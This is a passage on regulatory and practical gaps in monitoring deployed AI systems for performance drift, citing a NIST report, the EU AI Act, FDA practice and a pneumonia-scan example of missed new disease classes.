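In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists obstacles to monitoring, including the difficulty of detecting drift, the lack of correct labels to compare outputs with, and the cost of long-term monitoring. Workshop participants said it's often unclear what to monitor or what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. The report sets no requirements and is mainly about generative AI. It discusses drift and declining performance but doesn't mention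 new classes.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they reach the market. According to Solozobov, the monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but neither the Act nor comparable rules for banks specify how much evidence is enough. US banking guidance, for example, requires banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, but doesn't define adequate evidence for the period before those outcomes are known.

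Like European authorities, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, stresses monitoring but doesn't specify methods for detecting a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Many developers apparently do little monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The same paper lists new disease patterns as one cause of degradation, so researchers have recognized the problem, although these descriptions of the official rules mention only performance.

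An operator can monitor performance carefully and still miss a new class. Suppose experts check a sample of pneumonia scans every month, but their form lists only the diseases the model was trained to recognize. When a new disease appears, they have to record it as one of those diseases, and if the model predicted the same one, its prediction counts as correct. Adding "none of these" to the form would let the experts report the new disease.
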